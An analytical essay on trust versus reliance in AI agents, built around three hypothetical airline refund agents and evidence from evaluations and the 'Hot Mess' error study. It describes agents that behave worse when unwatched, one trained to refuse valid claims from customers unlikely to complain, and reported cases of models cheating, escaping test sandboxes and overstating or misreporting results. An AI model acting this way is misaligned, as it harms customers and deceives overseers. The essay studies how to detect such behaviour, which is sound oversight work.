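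Capability and trustworthiness are easily confused. The Google and OpenAI employees who supported Anthropic in court, for example, argued that current models are not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal targeting decisions. Unreliability doesn't show that a model is untrustworthy, but a failure rate that is too high or unknown is reason enough to keep human oversight. An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong exceeds the airline's limit of 0.2% however honest it is. As models improve, inferring trustworthiness from capability is the more dangerous mistake, because a good test result may show only skill, which doesn't by itself justify removing the reviewer.

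### Three refund agents

Suppose the airline is choosing between three agents. The first is honest and says when it is unsure, but it gets 2% of requests wrong at random, whether or not anyone is watching.

The second model is more skilled, but it skips identity checks unless there are signs that someone will check its work. It gets 0.1% of requests wrong when there are such signs and 3% wrong when there are not.

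The third is just as skilled, but its developers rewarded it for saving money, and it learned to keep payouts low. It always refuses valid claims from the 2% of customers who are least likely to complain.

| Agent | Failure rate when watched | Failure rate when unwatched | Outcome consistency when watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy but honest | 2% | 2% | 0.92 |
| Skilled, cuts corners | 0.1% | 3% | 0.996 |
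| Skilled, wrong goal | 2% | 2% | 1 |

Of the three agents, only the one that cuts corners would pass the airline's test, and it is the worst of them once the airline stops monitoring it. The agent with the wrong goal scores perfectly on the Princeton measure of consistency because it treats the same claim the same way every time.

The airline would also need a different remedy for each agent. A better model would fix the clumsy one, and until then the airline could let it handle only the requests it is sure about. For the corner-cutter, the airline would need tests that the agent cannot tell apart from real work. To catch the agent with the wrong goal, someone has to look at which claims it refuses as well as how many, and then correct its training, because a more capable version would only be better at picking customers who won't complain.

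Some real models resemble the second agent. In the small experiment on evaluation awareness, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often when the prompt didn't mention a benchmark.

### Relying on something and trusting it

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from mere reliance. The modern discussion began with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which starts from the fact that people cannot guard everything they care about by themselves and must let others look after some of it. In Baier's account, to trust someone is to rely on their good will, which gives them the power to do harm.

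Baier notes that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". One of her examples is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular daily walks as a clock. They relied on his habits without trusting him to keep them, so if he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

In 1994, Richard Holton defined trust partly as a readiness to feel betrayed if the trusted person fails you and grateful if they don't. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that many later writers treat every breach of trust as a betrayal, although Baier allowed that some people are only let down. On either view, a driver whose car breaks down has relied on the car, and it would be odd to accuse it of betrayal.

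Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this distinction to AI and considers three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting something means having good grounds to expect it to perform. The affective account also requires the trusted party to have suitable motives, and the normative account requires that people can hold it responsible. AI meets only the conditions of the rational account, which Ryan says describes reliance rather than trust. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise argues that medical AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

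Ryan's conclusion matters in practice because people who call an AI system trustworthy may blame the system for a failure when they should blame whoever built it or chose to use it.

Even if only reliance applies to AI, the three refund agents would still differ, and the airline can describe the differences without mentioning motives or betrayal, although "can this agent be trusted?" would be the wrong question and the objection would seem to lose half of its distinction. A car has no motives, but test results were a poor reason to depend on the diesel cars that Volkswagen sold until 2015, because their software recognised an emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. The case also supports Ryan's concern about blame, since regulators punished the company and its managers.

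The important question for autonomy is therefore whether a person is justified in depending on a system when they can't check it. Ryan would call this justified reliance and others call it trustworthiness, but both descriptions require the same evidence.

### What a good record can justify

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer an account of that evidence in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They ask how scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation that has too many steps for anyone to follow. Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, people are justified in believing what they see in good light without knowing how eyes work.

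By the same reasoning, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that it is:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes to the model's assumptions
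- the history of successes and failures with the methods that the simulation uses
- the knowledge of experts who build and assess such simulations

This account suits language models, because nobody can follow all of their calculations either. It implies that an airline can depend on its agent without understanding how the agent reaches decisions, if the agent's record and the other evidence are good enough.

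The difficulty is deciding which process the record belongs to. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this "generality problem" against Goldman's theory in 1998. The process that produces a belief fits many descriptions, and it may be reliable under one and unreliable under another. The corner-cutting agent's process can be described as "handling refunds" or as "handling refunds that nobody will check". The agent handles 99.9% of refunds correctly under review, but would handle 97% correctly without it.

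Users of a climate simulation seldom need to worry that it behaves differently when watched, because it does the same calculation whoever reads the result. If an agent responds to signs of being watched, a good record under supervision justifies relying on it only under supervision. Computational reliabilism therefore supports testing, but the tests have to cover the conditions in which people will rely on the agent.

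The theory also concerns beliefs, which are true or false, while an agent's actions can do very different amounts of harm. A process's record may therefore be good enough to justify believing its output but not good enough to justify letting the chemical plant agent act on it.

### Evidence from real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has compared models' benchmark results with how well they do the work of its own staff. It combines the results of many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also gives models tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. People grade the output against the requirements an employee would have to meet.

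*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch's work Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have a model check its own work.

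An earlier round showed a mismatch in the other direction. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the index in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that both models averaged 65% on the work tasks.

A score of 65% means that the output met an average of 65% of the requirements, not that 65% of the tasks were acceptable. Epoch would automate a task only at 100%. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each independently 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Hong and colleagues add that models may be meeting the easier requirements first, so the last few could take much longer to meet than the first.

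They also removed one simple charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. This selection makes it less surprising that no model passed any of the remaining tasks.

Epoch's results are good evidence that benchmark scores poorly predict whether work meets a specification. They are weaker evidence about trustworthiness, since a cluttered chart shows poor judgment rather than dishonesty. One failure in the October round is more relevant to trustworthiness. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. This may have been an honest mistake, but it would have misled a manager who read only the report.

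*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", suggests that the agents also overstated their results. An agent with the same modest skill that reported its results accurately would be much easier to supervise.

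Other tests rank the two leading models differently. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work that gives partial credit. Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. OpenAI also says Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable on a set of legal assignments where an invented citation means a score of zero. Astra may be better at law and worse at Epoch's kind of research.

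A less flattering possible explanation comes from the blogger Zvi, who writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like. If so, its scores would be too high on tests with AI graders and lower under hand grading like Epoch's. This is one commentator's impression, so it should be tested by having people and AI graders mark the same work.

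There is also evidence that a model can become more capable and better behaved at once. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than most recent Claude models to suspect that it was being tested, so its behavior may have improved less in real use than in the test.

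### Systematic and random error

The clumsy agent and the agent with the wrong goal both fail on 2% of requests, but only the second fails in a consistent direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more typical of AI models. Their work builds on a blog post by one of the team, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who pointed out that humans are highly intelligent and often very inconsistent, whereas people who fear that a superintelligent AI will pursue the wrong goal usually assume that it will do so very consistently.

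The study divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around their average. The team calls the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all its error is random.

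For a single pass-or-fail check that a model passes with probability p, the total error is 1 − p. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

The clumsy refund agent passes each request 98% of the time, so its error-incoherence is 98%. The agent with the wrong goal always fails the same requests, so its error-incoherence is 0%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, such as whether a model wants to survive. They usually ran each task at least 30 times. For the software repairs, they recorded which of a program's tests each attempt passed and measured error as the squared distance from passing every test.

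The clearest result was that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models often reason for longer on harder questions, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the team trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which the team takes as a sign that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

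Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the clumsy refund agent is a better example of future failures than the agent that keeps payouts low.

Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced its variance in proportion to the number of answers but left its bias unchanged. Similarly, a majority vote of three runs cuts an agent's error rate from 10% to 2.8% if its errors are random, but has no effect if it is always wrong on the same requests. The team notes that averaging and voting rarely work for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

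The link between long reasoning and error-incoherence is also weaker evidence than it looks. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so long reasoning may be a symptom of a confused attempt rather than the cause of random errors. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues more generally that the experiments leave that paper's conclusion open.

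The most detailed criticism is by the blogger RobertM, who objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure is a share of the error and doesn't show how much error there is. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent while hardly ever making a mistake. Under the pass-or-fail formula, an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time likewise has an error-incoherence of 99.9%. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question, however, counts as perfectly coherent.

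RobertM also argues that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a tendency to do the wrong thing. The smallest models in the imitation experiment missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path to it, and nobody would say they were pursuing another goal. The conflation objection therefore also applies to this study, which was meant to separate two kinds of failure. Systematic error alone doesn't show whether an agent never learned the refund policy or is working against it.

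The researchers accepted part of the criticism. An earlier version of the abstract called the measure "incoherence", and the team changed the name to make its narrow meaning clearer. But Sohl-Dickstein maintained in a reply to RobertM that it is much better for a model's remaining errors to be random, because its bad actions are then less likely to build on one another. He also expects measured trends in error to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments.

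For a given failure rate, random errors are usually easier to survive than coordinated ones, so it is worth measuring how much of a model's error is of each kind. But the study cannot show how common wrong goals are, because its tasks had known correct answers and the team believes that the models' training objectives matched what their developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, that mismatch will account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable. The refund agent rewarded for saving money is an example. The models studied are also from 2025, well behind those that companies now want to run unsupervised.

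### Whether only the total failure rate matters

A practical user may reply that the cause of a failure doesn't matter. If two agents both mishandle 2% of refunds, the airline pays the same compensation whether the cause was confusion or a wrong goal. A gas leak is equally poisonous whichever agent opened the valve. On this view, the airline should ask for the failure rate and set aside questions about trust.

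The reply is correct if an agent's failures don't depend on whether anyone is watching or how much is at stake. The failure rate that testers measure is then an unbiased estimate of the rate in real use, and multiplying it by the average loss per failure gives the expected loss. The clumsy agent meets both conditions, so its failure rate is nearly all the airline needs to know about it.

If an agent fails more often when it thinks it is unwatched, its failure rate in real use depends on how much of its work it thinks is watched. Suppose the airline marks a tenth of requests for review before the corner-cutting agent handles them, and the agent fails on 0.1% of marked requests and 3% of the rest. The reviewers find a failure rate of 0.1%, but the real rate is 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 3%, or about 2.7%. The user was right to care about the total failure rate, but the reviewers' report covers only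 the marked requests.

Failures that depend on the stakes cause trouble even when the total rate is accurate. The average loss per action is

average failure rate × average stake + covariance of the two

where the stake is what a failure on that action would cost. The covariance is zero if the agent is equally likely to fail at any stake, and positive if it fails more often when more is at stake.

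Suppose that of 10,000 refunds a day, 9,900 are worth $50 and 100 are worth $5,000, and that each failure costs the airline the full amount. An agent that fails on 0.2% of requests at random costs the airline about $2,000 a day. An agent with the same failure rate whose 20 daily failures are all on large refunds costs it $100,000. A clumsy agent could fail this way if large claims were harder to handle. An agent trained to save money has another reason to fail on large claims, because refusing a valid one saves more.

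A defender of the reply could answer that "unwatched" and "high stakes" are just conditions, like a storm or a customer who writes in Spanish, and that a proper operational profile should include them. This is a good answer, and it makes trustworthiness much less mysterious. But the unwatched condition is harder to test than requests in Spanish, which a tester can simply collect, because observing an agent may change the behaviour the tester wants to measure.

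The airline can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which refunds to check after the agent has finished. The agent then can't tell which refunds will be checked, so the checks measure the service that customers receive. If the agent cuts corners whenever it sees no reviewer, its 3% failure rate will apply to the checked refunds too, and 100 checks will have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If it behaves well because any refund might be checked, customers will get the lower failure rate.

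Checking an agent's actions afterwards is of little use when even one serious failure is unacceptable. If the chemical plant agent did harm only in a situation that arises once in ten years, random checks of its ordinary valve adjustments could find no problems until that day. The owners would have to test the agent in a convincing staging of that situation, learn what its training rewarded, or keep a separate valve that it cannot override.
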